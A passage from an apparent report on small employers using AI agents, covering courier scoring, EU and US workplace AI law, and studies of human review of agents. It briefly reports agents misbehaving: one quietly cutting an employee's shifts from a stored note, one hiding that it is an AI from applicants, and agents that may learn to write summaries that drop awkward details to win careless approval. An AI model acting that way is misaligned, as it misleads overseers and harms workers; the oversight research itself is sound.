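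A judge upheld the supervision that month. Glovo stressed that neither the court nor the prosecutors had ordered it to hire 40,000 couriers, LaPresse reported. In June Foodinho asked for the supervision to end. The prosecutors objected. According to Sky TG24's *Glovo, pm Milano* (2026), they said that although couriers' pay had risen, about 30% of their activity was still unpaid, and that the company should employ them. On 21 September the judge rejected the prosecutors' request to establish that the couriers were employees and left the question to the labour courts, Zazoom's *Rider Glovo il gip respinge l’istanza del pm* (2026) reports.

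These proceedings concern pay, but the score is relevant to whether the couriers are employees. Foodinho has maintained that couriers decide freely when to work. The data protection authority found that the score limited this freedom, since a courier who often stayed at home would later have fewer shifts to choose from. A small firm that lets an AI agent rank freelancers for jobs could be creating similar evidence that they are employees.

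### Consistency and favouritism

There is a reasonable case for scoring couriers. A dispatcher who hands out shifts can give his friends the best evenings, and the other couriers may never be able to prove it. A formula applies the same rules to every courier in the city, and it can be published, checked and corrected for everyone at once.

The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) reports a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. According to a later summary, the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, 60% thought algorithmic management tools had improved their decisions. American managers commonly thought the tools reduced bias, while those in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or an increase. These are managers' opinions of their own decisions, so they are weak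 evidence that the decisions were fair to anyone else.

The same survey found that 90% of American firms, 79% of firms in the four European countries and 40% of Japanese firms had at least one tool for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers. This broad definition includes ordinary scheduling software. Tools that evaluate workers were much rarer outside the United States, at 35% in Europe and 11% in Japan.

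Nearly two thirds of the managers who used such tools had at least one concern about them. The most common, at 28%, was that nobody could say who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% said they could not follow the software's logic. Nearly 90% of managers said their firm had some safeguard, such as guidelines or audits, so having a safeguard evidently doesn't settle who is accountable for a mistake.

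The OECD's summary does not break down its figures by firm size, but they probably describe larger employers, since a company of ten rarely has a mid-level manager to survey. High cost was the main reason for not adopting the tools, and it would normally deter small firms more. However, a general-purpose AI agent that can score staff costs far less than the specialized systems of a few years ago.

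Foodinho used one formula to score every courier in a city, which would have prevented a dispatcher from favouring his friends. But in Florence, customers, who had no duty to be fair, controlled a third of the score. The formula's flaws also affected every courier it scored.

*A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (2022), by Daniel Ravid and colleagues, combined 94 samples covering more than 23,000 people. It found no evidence that electronic monitoring improves performance, but it did find that monitoring increases stress. Workers had better attitudes where the employer was open about the monitoring and made it less invasive. Most of the kinds of monitoring covered were milder than using a score to allocate shifts, so the analysis may understate the stress that couriers in Marco's position feel.

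### A score for ten people

A busy courier makes well over a hundred deliveries a month. A shop assistant might get ten customer ratings in that time, which is too few to separate good work from luck. Suppose a shop has ten equally good employees who each please nine customers out of ten. With ten ratings each, every employee has about a 26% chance of scoring 80% or lower, and the chance that at least one will is about 95%. With 200 ratings each, a score that low would almost never occur.

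Scaling the scores as Foodinho did would make this worse. The lowest scorer in a team of ten would get a 0 even if the whole team were excellent. If the agent then used the score to fill the roster, one unlucky month could start a loop like Marco's.

Unlike Foodinho's reviewers, the owner can consider what led to a score. She may remember that the two complaints about Mia came from the same customer on a day when the till was broken. But she may also like Mia better than Tom, and favouritism can be worse in a small team because nobody else is there to correct it. A score based on ten ratings won't correct it either. If the problem is who gets the Saturday shifts, she can rotate them, which treats everyone alike and requires no scores.

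For appraisals, the agent can keep a list of dated facts, such as when each person arrived and which shifts changed at short notice, without adding them up. Each employee should be able to read his own entries and add an explanation, which Foodinho's couriers could not do with an anonymous thumbs-down. The owner should keep the list in a file that the program never gives the agent when it draws up a roster. If she only tells the agent to ignore the list, it may still influence who gets which shifts.

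## What statutes require of a small employer

Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho under rules that predate AI agents. Legislators have since passed laws on AI in the workplace, but some have not taken effect, and others cover only platforms or larger employers. Suppose a garden centre with twelve employees uses one AI agent to screen job applicants, draw up the roster and prepare yearly appraisals. In December 2026, its legal duties depend on whether it is in the EU or the United States and, within the United States, on the state.

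### High-risk uses under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its most detailed duties for "high-risk" systems, a category that depends mainly on a system's intended use. Its list of high-risk uses in employment includes recruiting and selecting people, deciding on promotion or dismissal, monitoring or evaluating performance, and allocating tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits.

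The garden centre's screening and appraisals clearly belong there. Its rostering is less clear. Fitting shifts to people's contracts and stated availability does not involve judging their behaviour, but Tom's agent stored a note about who cancels on Saturdays and used it to hand out shifts, which arguably does.

Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out that not every AI system used in employment is high-risk. The Act exempts narrow or preparatory tasks, such as sorting applications into folders, unless the system profiles people. Ranking applicants by suitability is almost certainly profiling.

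The garden centre would be a deployer, and the Act sets no minimum headcount for deployers. The European Commission's *Article 26* lists their duties.

| Duty of the deployer | What it would mean at the garden centre |
|---|---|
| Use the system according to its instructions | The owner has to read the vendor's instructions |
| Assign oversight to someone with competence, training and authority | She has the authority but may need training |
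| Keep the input data she controls relevant and representative | She shouldn't let the agent appraise staff on one unusual month |
| Monitor the system, and suspend it if it presents a risk | She needs some way of noticing, and a way to run the roster by hand |
| Keep automatic logs for at least six months | She may have to download them |
| Tell staff before using it on them, and tell applicants | A short written notice to each group |

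The logging duty covers only logs under the deployer's control. If the agent is a subscription service, the vendor may hold the logs and delete them after a month. The owner would then have complied with the Act but be unable to reconstruct a decision.

The Act's duty to report a "serious incident" can extend to breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, including the ban on discrimination. If the owner found that her agent had marked down every applicant over 50, she would have to inform the vendor immediately and then the authorities, and her report would be evidence against her. This gives her an incentive not to look for such faults, although a regulator would probably be more lenient with an owner who reported a fault than with one who ignored it.

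### The start date moved to December 2027

None of the duties in the table applies to the garden centre yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU delayed them by adopting amendments known as the digital omnibus. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, is 2 December 2027. The official reason for the delay, given in the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is that the technical standards for vendors were late and member states were slow to set up the bodies that would check compliance.

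An agent that is already on sale may stay outside the rules for longer. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the rules apply to a system that reaches the EU market before the new date only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. The model behind an agent can change often, as Luna's apparently did, and a new model may decide the same case differently. Such a change seems substantial, but vendors have a commercial reason to call it routine maintenance. The owner can ask her vendor to state its position in writing.

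Some parts of the AI Act already apply. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and the European Commission's guidelines extend the ban to job applicants. The garden centre's agent may therefore interview applicants by phone, but it may not score how nervous they sound. Since August 2026 vendors have had to design systems that interact directly with people to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. Luna's practice of not telling applicants that it is an AI would be hard to defend in the EU.

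The omnibus also softened the duty to train staff. Employers previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they have to take measures to support that understanding. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union cite the burden on smaller enterprises in particular as the reason for the change. An hour the owner spends with the two employees who use the agent would probably count as such a measure.

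For now, most of a small employer's obligations come from older laws. The GDPR applies to the garden centre, including Article 22 on solely automated decisions. EU discrimination law covers employers of every size, so a rejected applicant can sue a firm with twelve employees. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which sets out the Act as amended, includes a clause that lets member states keep or adopt rules more favourable to workers. In Germany, for example, the employees of a business with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council, and the employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor staff.

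### Relief for small firms, and how an owner becomes a provider

Orrick's list of the AI Act's relief for small and medium-sized firms includes simpler technical documentation, more proportionate quality management, priority access to supervised test schemes, and lower caps on fines. The omnibus extended much of this relief to companies with fewer than 750 people. Nearly all of it helps providers, the companies that develop AI systems or sell them under their own name. The garden centre just uses an AI system, so only the lower cap on fines matters to it.

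The maximum fine for breaching the deployer's duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small one. If the garden centre turns over €1.5 million a year, its maximum fine would be €45,000, which is about a year's pay for one employee.

But the owner could become a provider without meaning to. The Act places the provider's duties on a deployer who changes the intended purpose of an ordinary system in a way that makes it high-risk. A garden centre could not realistically carry out these duties for one vacancy, since they include a risk management system, technical documentation, a formal assessment of whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and registration in an EU database.

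Whether the vendor or the owner counts as the provider depends on what the vendor intended the system for, judging by its instructions, terms and advertising. If the vendor sells the agent as a recruitment tool, the vendor is the provider. If it sells a general office assistant and its terms exclude hiring decisions, an owner who uses the assistant to rank applicants has probably changed its purpose and become the provider herself. The answer is less clear if the vendor advertises the agent for "any business task" and never mentions hiring. The omnibus text published by the European Union extends the simplified quality management procedure from the smallest providers to all small and medium-sized ones. That procedure would reduce the owner's paperwork but leave most of her duties in place. She would do better to choose a product sold for recruitment, or to stop using the general one to judge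 people, before December 2027.

### Platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 has stricter rules than the AI Act but covers fewer employers. It applies to digital labour platforms, which are businesses that use automated systems to organize paid work by individuals for customers who request it online. A garden centre whose own employees sell plants is not one. But the directive has no general exemption for small platforms, so the owner could come under it if she added a website for booking freelance gardeners and had the agent assign the jobs.

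She could not then let the agent process data about the gardeners' emotional state or private conversations, collect data when they are not working, or try to predict whether they will join a union. A human would have to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a gardener's account. She would have to give the gardener written reasons, without being asked, by the day the decision took effect. She would have two weeks to reply if the gardener requested a review. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) describes the rights more generally as information about automated systems, human review of significant decisions and a way to contest them.

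The directive's rule on closing accounts has none of Article 22's exceptions for consent or contracts, and the directive expressly covers temporary suspensions, the decisions at issue in Uber's current dispute with the Dutch regulator. It also protects people who check the software from being dismissed for overruling it. It does not specify how carefully they must review each case, so the Amsterdam judgment on "purely symbolic" review will remain useful.

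Most member states missed the 2 December 2026 deadline for writing the directive into national law. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, counted three that had adopted the necessary laws: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. About half of the others were debating bills. The day after the deadline, Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, and Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, both counted four. Haász's report, in Hungarian, is filed under those three countries and Lithuania, so Lithuania is probably the fourth.

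The delay matters because a directive does not normally bind private companies until a state turns it into national law. A courier in Milan can now rely on the new rules against Foodinho, while an Uber driver in Amsterdam still depends on the GDPR. The European Commission can take late states to court, which may lead to fines, but these go to the EU budget rather than to drivers.

### A proposal for ordinary employers

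The European Commission is preparing a Quality Jobs Act that could extend some of these protections to conventional workplaces. Its *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) lists algorithmic management first among five areas for new rules, which aim to make automated decisions more transparent and limit excessive monitoring. The European Parliament had already asked for legislation in its resolution *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (December 2025).

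The European Commission had not published its proposal for the Quality Jobs Act by the end of the first week of December. The construction unions' federation EFBWW says 800 workers rallied outside the Commission's headquarters on 1 December with their demands for the act. Teraz.sk's *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026) reported on 7 December that unions wanted the Commission to rework the text and that publication was due on 15 December. DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* says the Commission had not confirmed whether it would propose one directive or several.

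The garden centre has time to prepare. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, and the deadline for national laws implementing it came five years later. At that pace, new rules on algorithmic management would bind ordinary employers in about 2031.

Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that current EU law leaves a gap for ordinary employees. The Platform Work Directive doesn't cover them, the AI Act doesn't cover tools outside its definition of AI, and a system can satisfy the GDPR while setting unreasonable targets or unfair rosters. This gap could affect the garden centre. If its agent truthfully told all twelve employees that it would schedule them for split shifts at a day's notice, the arrangement might not break any data protection rule. National working time law might prohibit the worst rosters,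 but not every roster that makes employees miserable.

They want independent human review, a duty to suspend harmful systems, and a clear rule that employers stay responsible for software they buy. They also want workers to bargain over how employers introduce such systems, and cite an OECD experiment in which consulting the workers improved job quality without losing the productivity gains. The experiment involved three German firms, too few to settle the matter. Still, an owner with twelve employees can consult all of them over one lunch, which a large company can't.

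Demand for rules comes partly from how common these tools are. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an October survey in which 42% of small, medium-sized and somewhat larger EU companies used AI or algorithmic management. That figure covers far more than delegation to agents. It would include, for example, a firm that uses AI only to write advertisements.

### Twelve employees under US federal law

In the United States, the garden centre, with twelve employees, would normally be too small for most federal discrimination law, which starts at 15 employees, or 20 for age claims. But seasonal hiring can change that. Title VII, the main statute, covers an employer that had 15 or more employees on each working day in at least 20 calendar weeks of the current or previous year, and part-time staff count. If the garden centre hires three extra people from the start of March to the end of July, it has 15 employees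 for about 21 weeks, so Title VII applies to it that year and the next, even when it is back to twelve.

A few federal statutes have no such threshold. Section 1981, a civil rights law from 1866, bans race discrimination in contracts, including employment contracts, by employers of any size. But the worker has to prove intentional discrimination, which is difficult when a model favours one group though nobody designed it to. Federal wage law covers most businesses with yearly sales of at least $500,000, so the garden centre normally owes overtime if the agent's roster puts someone over 40 hours in a week.

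The law on consumer reports may matter more. It requires an employer to warn an applicant, and provide a copy of the report, before rejecting the applicant based on a report from an outside agency. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) describes *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, a lawsuit filed in California in January 2026 alleging that a hiring software company created profiles and scores of applicants without adequate disclosure. If courts decide that such scores are consumer reports, employers of any size that buy them may have to show them to the applicants they reject.

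### States that cover smaller employers

State laws reach further down.

| Place | Smallest employer covered | Main rule for an employer that uses AI | In force since |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 5 employees | Discrimination law covers automated decisions; keep the records for four years | October 2025 |
| Illinois | 1 employee | No AI use with a discriminatory effect; tell people that AI is in use | January 2026 |
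| Connecticut | 1 employee | Using AI is no defence to a discrimination claim | October 2026 |
| New York City | No minimum in the audit law | Yearly independent bias audit and advance notice for hiring and promotion tools | Enforced since July 2023 |

Each of these statutes would cover the garden centre if its twelve employees worked in its jurisdiction. California's record-keeping rule is much stricter than the EU's six-month requirement. An owner who relies on her vendor's default storage period could easily breach California's rule, because it covers the data the system used as well as its results.

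These laws also differ on how far a person can rely on the agent before the rules apply. Suppose the garden centre gets 80 applications for one job, and the owner reads only the ten that the agent ranked highest. California's rules cover systems that help a person decide, so they apply even though she makes the final choice. Connecticut's law, according to Mills, covers an output that is a "substantial factor" in a decision, or one that meaningfully alters the outcome. The ranking did that for the 70 people whose applications she never opened. New York City's rules cover a score if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The owner relied on the score alone when she set aside the 70, so she probably needs an audit. If she had read all 80 applications and treated the score as a minor factor, she probably wouldn't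 need one.

Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, does not apply to a decision with real human involvement. American legislators seem to have recognized that employers could easily add a person at the end of the process to avoid such a rule.

#### Laws against blaming the AI

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed someone cannot defend a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule applies to businesses of any size, including a twelve-person garden centre, and to claims by customers as well as employees. The owner can still contest liability by arguing that her agent didn't cause the loss, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly to blame.

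Connecticut's SB 5 has a similar rule for discrimination claims. AB 316 took effect nine months earlier and is broader, so although Mills calls Connecticut the first state to remove the defence, it may at most be the first to do so specifically for employment. The state's human rights commission may consider evidence of bias testing, but testing doesn't guarantee that an employer will win. From October 2027, Connecticut employers will also have to tell people what such a tool is called, what it is for, how it assesses them and which kinds of data it uses. SB 5 also requires employers to disclose whether certain large layoffs are related to AI, but this doesn't apply to a firm with twelve employees.

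The defence these laws remove was already weak. US courts generally treat software as an instrument of its user, and Judge Lin had noted in the *Workday* case that employers can't escape liability by delegating hiring. The statutes probably save claimants time and legal fees more than they change results. They may help most before anyone goes to court, when an owner tells a rejected applicant that the system made the decision and the applicant has to choose whether to give up.

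#### The bias audit in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent auditor to compare how often a tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, or how it scores them. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If the tool selects 30% of one group and 60% of another, the ratio for the first is 0.5. The employer has to publish a summary but does not have to reach any particular ratio, so this law allows it to keep using a tool with a bad result. But publishing a ratio of 0.5 would give a claimant useful evidence under discrimination law.

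A garden centre that fills two jobs a year has too few applicants for such a calculation. The city's rules let an employer rely on an audit that pools data from several employers, which works if the vendor has commissioned one for the same tool. But an owner who writes her own instructions for a general-purpose agent has in effect made her own tool, which a vendor's audit is unlikely to cover.

Penalties are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so thirty days could cost up to $44,000. In practice the risk has been small. Mills reports that a state comptroller's audit in December 2025 found the city's enforcement "ineffective", with misrouted complaints and superficial checks of published audits. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors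 found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The responsible department has promised to adopt most of the audit's recommendations.

#### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI in 2024, postponed it, and then replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. Mills writes that the new law requires developers and deployers to use "reasonable care" to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but that was the central duty of the 2024 act, so Mills may be describing the old law. Many compliance guides also still describe the 2024 act, so an owner in Colorado should check any checklist against the text of SB 26-189.

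### Federal attempts to override the states

Supporters of a single national standard have tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a federal law to override them.

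An executive order can't repeal a state statute. The owner has to comply until Congress overrides the statute or a court strikes it down. Mills reported in late November 2026 that there was no federal law on AI in hiring and that employers still faced differing state and local rules. Even a federal override might leave many of those rules in place, because the moratorium proposed in 2025 would have exempted laws that apply to both AI and other methods. A similar law would probably leave an ordinary state ban on discriminatory hiring in force, but would be more likely to override New York City's audit requirement.

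### Whether to exempt small firms

Compliance work doesn't shrink in proportion to the size of the firm. If reading the rules, writing notices and checking records takes 40 hours a year at any firm, that is 3 hours and 20 minutes per employee at the garden centre and two minutes per employee at a company with 1,200. The garden centre's owner would also do the work herself, perhaps in hours she would otherwise have spent reading what the agent sent out. If so, the rule would leave her staff worse off, because paperwork would have replaced actual oversight.

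One argument against exempting small employers is that an applicant rejected because of his age loses the same job whether the firm has twelve employees or 1,200, and he usually can't tell from the advertisement how many it has. American firms with fewer than 20 employees employ roughly one private-sector worker in six, so federal thresholds leave out a lot of people. State laws cover many of them, but the coverage varies by state.

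AI agents also weaken the reasoning behind headcount thresholds. Headcount used to be a fair guide to how many people an employer's decisions could affect, because somebody had to read each application. With an agent, a garden centre with twelve employees can screen 2,000 applicants over a weekend. An agent may also bring an employer below the threshold. If two of a business's 16 employees leave and an agent takes over their work, the business will eventually fall outside Title VII's coverage. A threshold based on the number of people the agent assesses would avoid this, though owners would find that number harder to track than their payroll.

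Lawmakers can also reduce the duties without removing them. Colorado's 2024 act would have excused many deployers with fewer than 50 employees from writing a risk management policy and impact assessments, but they would still have had to tell people about the AI. Williams Jimenez (2026), in *Parliament Has Spoken*, proposes a similar approach to EU rules on stress and mental health at work. Small firms would get simplified tools approved by national authorities, lighter documentation, and advice before any penalty, but they would not be exempt. This approach would also suit AI, because much of what a small employer lacks is a reliable list of what to check, and a public authority can write one list for thousands of firms.

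Statutory duties differ in how much work they take and whom they help. A notice to applicants takes a few minutes to write, and it gives a rejected person a reason to ask questions. Explaining a rejection takes longer, but the employer only has to do it when someone asks. An impact assessment for a firm with twelve employees may take days, and nobody may ever read it. It would make sense to excuse small firms from the assessment but still require notices and explanations.

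Weak enforcement in New York City supports the same choice. An office that missed most of the possible violations at 32 companies will not inspect thousands of garden centres, so a duty to file documents would mainly burden the owners honest enough to comply. If rejected applicants know that an agent ranked them and can ask why, they can question the decision without waiting for an inspection.

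## Whether human review catches an agent's errors

Many of these laws leave the checking to a person. The EU's AI Act, for example, calls for the person overseeing a high-risk system to stay alert to automation bias. Vendors also tell customers to check what their agents produce. Human review helps only if the reviewer notices wrong decisions. In experiments, people often miss them and sometimes overrule correct decisions.

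### Screening applicants with biased advice

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the United States to screen résumés. Each scenario described a job and five male candidates, and participants had four minutes to choose three for interview. Two candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the researchers had checked beforehand that these four work histories were about equally good. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations to control exactly how biased the advice was.

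Without AI advice, or with even-handed advice, participants favoured White and other candidates about equally. For high-status jobs, the chance that a participant picked more White candidates than others was 49% without advice. It rose to 90% when the AI recommended only the White candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only the other candidates. Participants copied milder bias almost exactly, favouring White candidates 75% of the time when the AI did so 74% of the time.

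Hiring experience made no significant difference. In some conditions, the advice swayed even participants who rated it as poor. Some participants first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status, similar to those used in workplace bias training. They seemed about 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. This evidence is too weak for an owner to rely on such a test to protect her applicants.

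The participants signed up online and were not professional recruiters, and many were not paying close attention. The researchers discarded 345 of the original 2,300 trials because the participant had picked the unqualified candidate, whom the AI never recommended.

Strictly speaking, the experiment doesn't show automation bias, because no evidence contradicted the AI's advice. The four candidates were equally good, so choosing the recommended ones was reasonable in any single scenario, and the bias was visible only across many. A shop owner who approves one shortlist at a time could pass on an agent's bias even if each of her decisions is reasonable.

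### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Reviewers can also check less carefully because the AI is good. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models a reviewer who decides whether a careful check is worth the effort. Suppose a right decision is worth 100 points to her and a wrong one nothing, and a check always finds the right answer but takes effort worth 10 points to her. If the AI's advice leaves her 80% sure, she can expect 80 points from accepting it and 90 from checking, so she checks and decides correctly. If a better AI leaves her 95% sure, she can expect 95 points from accepting its advice, so she stops checking and gets one decision in 20 wrong.

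She comes out ahead on average, so she is not being lazy. But the calculation includes only her own gains and losses. If the decision is whether to dismiss Tom, he bears most of the loss from a mistake.

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 applicants for a software job on mathematical ability alone, with the first 12 as practice. He built the applications from an OECD survey that measured people's mathematical skills, so every decision had a right answer. He randomly assigned the recruiters to get either no AI advice or AI advice of a stated accuracy.

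| Advice | Accuracy of the AI alone | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| Worse AI | 75% | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| Better AI | 85% | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| Perfect AI | 100% | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the worse AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than the others, which is good evidence that people put in less effort when they believe the AI is accurate. The evidence that reduced effort led to worse decisions is weak. The one-point difference in accuracy between the groups with better and worse AI could easily be due to chance. The group with the worse AI did better on a second measure, which also counted recruiters' confidence, but that result was only borderline significant.

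Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. The better AI would have got 85 of 100 applications right by itself, but the recruiters using it got about 74 right, so they must have overturned about 11 more correct recommendations than wrong ones. Collins instead takes these figures as a reason to remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one altogether.

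Human review may add little when the reviewer knows nothing that the AI doesn't, as with the recruiters in this task. An owner who reorders paper cups by instinct may even do worse than her agent. But when she considers an employee's lateness, she may know about a dentist's appointment that the agent has no record of, and there is no answer key to show how often the agent is right.

Participants in Wilson's experiment followed biased advice, while those in Dell'Acqua's rejected a good deal of correct advice, even when the AI was perfect. Neither group could reliably tell which recommendations to overrule. Dell'Acqua's more experienced recruiters gained more than the others from the worse AI but less from the perfect one, probably because they trusted their own judgment more.

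### How developers supervise their agents

In both experiments, participants saw recommendations and had to make a decision. An agent may take dozens of steps before anyone checks its work, so its supervisor also has to decide what to check. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025 about how they supervise agents that write software. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so the findings may partly reflect one company's habits.

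The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, and reviewed the result, but they rarely watched it work. The researchers suggest this was because the developers had divided the work into small tasks that the agent finished quickly. When developers caught a mistake midway, their attempts to correct the agent often failed, and one said he had to stop it and start again with new instructions.

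The developers found the agent's code hard to review because they hadn't written it themselves. One spent a long time on a change as small as a font size. They also had to review everything again after each correction, since the agent might have changed something else. One developer still read and approved every line of serious work, because colleagues relied on him to know what the code did. Most took shortcuts, and a shop owner would probably take similar ones.

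| What developers relied on | The equivalent in a shop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's plan, as a guide to what it did | The message announcing how it will change the roster | A step that departed from the plan |
| Automatic tests of the code | A program that confirms nobody works over 38 hours | Anything untested, such as who lost Saturday shifts |
| A quick look | Skimming the week's messages to customers | A wrong answer that sounds right |
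| Trust, when the subject was unfamiliar | Accepting the agent's account of sick-pay law | Almost any mistake, because she doesn't know the law |

One developer gave the same task to two agents and trusted the answer more if they agreed. This helps only if the agents tend to make different mistakes, but Anthropic's shopkeeping agent and its AI chief executive tended to make the same ones.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody can follow everything an agent does. That seems right, but the interviews don't show how many errors got through. The developers were experts supervising work in their own field. An owner can read a roster more easily than a program, but she may know much less about employment law than the developers knew about code.

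### How oversight may wear out the overseer

Passi is also an author of a more pessimistic paper, published in August 2026. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them:

1. The person using an agent also has to oversee it, and it produces plans, messages and results faster than she can read them.
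2. The agent keeps asking her to approve things. Nearly all the requests are harmless, so she starts approving them without reading, a habit known as approval fatigue.
3. Because the agent now does the work, she gets out of practice and loses track of what is going on. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation: the more a machine can do, the less prepared its operator is for the rare occasion when she has to step in.
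4. If developers train agents on users' approvals, careless approvals count as successes. Agents may then learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes careless approval more likely.

The paper reviews other people's research and includes no new experiment. The first two steps fit what developers told interviewers. The evidence for lost skill comes mostly from other kinds of automation, users' own reports, and early work such as a study of brain activity during essay writing, which is weak evidence about checking a roster. The paper describes the training loop only as a potential one. A smaller version could develop in a single shop if the agent stored a note that the owner likes short summaries and then left awkward details out of them.

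Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks her to authorize actions as part of a longer plan. Dell'Acqua's results suggest another reply. The recruiters in his study adapted to a more accurate AI by spending less time on each application.

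Some of the paper's remedies, such as rotating reviewers or choosing ones who gain nothing from an approval, need more people than a small shop has. Others take little effort. The owner can write down her own view before she sees the agent's, for example by noting whom she would interview before she opens a ranking. She should not show the agent her note, since an agent that knows her opinion may repeat it, as Luna may have done after a leading question from Andon Labs' staff. She can also do the roster herself once a month to stay in practice.

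### Deciding before the agent acts

If there were fewer requests for approval, the owner could give each one more attention. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, September 2026) proposes moving much of the oversight to before the agent starts work. The paper addresses the same problem as Mitchell and colleagues, though it is not a direct reply to them.

Its main example is an agent that handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour for a professor who leads a research group. If she had to approve every item, she might as well not have the agent. Over a week, the agent declines many meetings, each for a good reason, but most of the people it turns away are students, because they tend to ask at short notice. The professor cares about supervising her students and would object to the pattern, though she would find nothing wrong with any single refusal.

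Baum and colleagues want the user to write down four kinds of guidance in advance. For the shop's roster, they might look like this:

- **Purpose:** keep the shop staffed within the wage budget.
- **Limits:** never change a shift at less than a day's notice unless the employee agrees.
- **Considerations:** share Saturdays evenly and respect family commitments.
- **Triggers for asking the owner:** any roster that would cut someone's monthly hours by more than a fifth.

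The agent then works within this guidance, and the owner regularly reviews its actions for patterns and revises the guidance. The trigger could have alerted her when Tom's hours fell, even if she didn't know the agent had stored a note about him.

Like the owner's other rules, the trigger works best if an ordinary program enforces it, in this case by calculating the hours and holding back the roster. Baum and colleagues also want safeguards outside the model, and the interviews with developers support this. One developer said his agent sometimes followed instructions and sometimes went off on a tangent, and several felt they had little control over what their agents did.

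The paper acknowledges that written guidance and inspection records can create an illusion of control, where the paperwork is in order but nobody is really checking. It also acknowledges that the method takes time and will fail if the person responsible gets no support. If users can't properly inspect and correct a high-risk agent, the paper favors postponing its use. The account is philosophical and untested, but it has a practical advantage over constant approvals, because the owner can think about fairness when she isn't working through a long series of requests.

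### How much an owner can read

Even with good guidance, the owner has to look at some of what the agent did. If it makes 40 decisions a day, she could read them all in 13 minutes at 20 seconds each, about the pace of Dell'Acqua's recruiters. At a minute each, roughly what Wilson's participants had for each qualified candidate, she would need 40 minutes. If she has to open the log and compare each answer with the shop's terms, each decision might take three minutes, for a total of two hours a day. An agent as busy as the professor's might make 300 decisions a day. The quickest reading would then take an hour and 40 minutes, and the careful check 15 hours.

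She could read a random sample instead. If a proportion *p* of the agent's decisions are wrong, each decision she reads is right with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* decisions in her sample are right with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that the sample contains at least one error is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. This assumes that one error doesn't make another more or less likely.

| Decisions in the sample | Chance of including an error if 1 in 20 is wrong | Chance if 1 in 1,000 is wrong |
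|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 1% |
| 50 | 92% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 10% |
| 300 | Almost 100% | 26% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

To have a 95% chance of reading at least one decision that contains a given error, a reviewer has to read about 60 randomly chosen decisions if the error occurs in 1 of every 20, and about 3,000 if it occurs in 1 of every 1,000. At one minute per decision, the review takes about one hour in the first case and 50 hours in the second.

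If the agent makes 1,000 decisions a month and gives a customer the wrong returns period in 50 of them, an owner who reads 50 decisions at random will very probably find the mistake. Because the error repeats, one example is enough for her to correct the instructions and prevent most of the 50 wrong answers that customers would have received next month.

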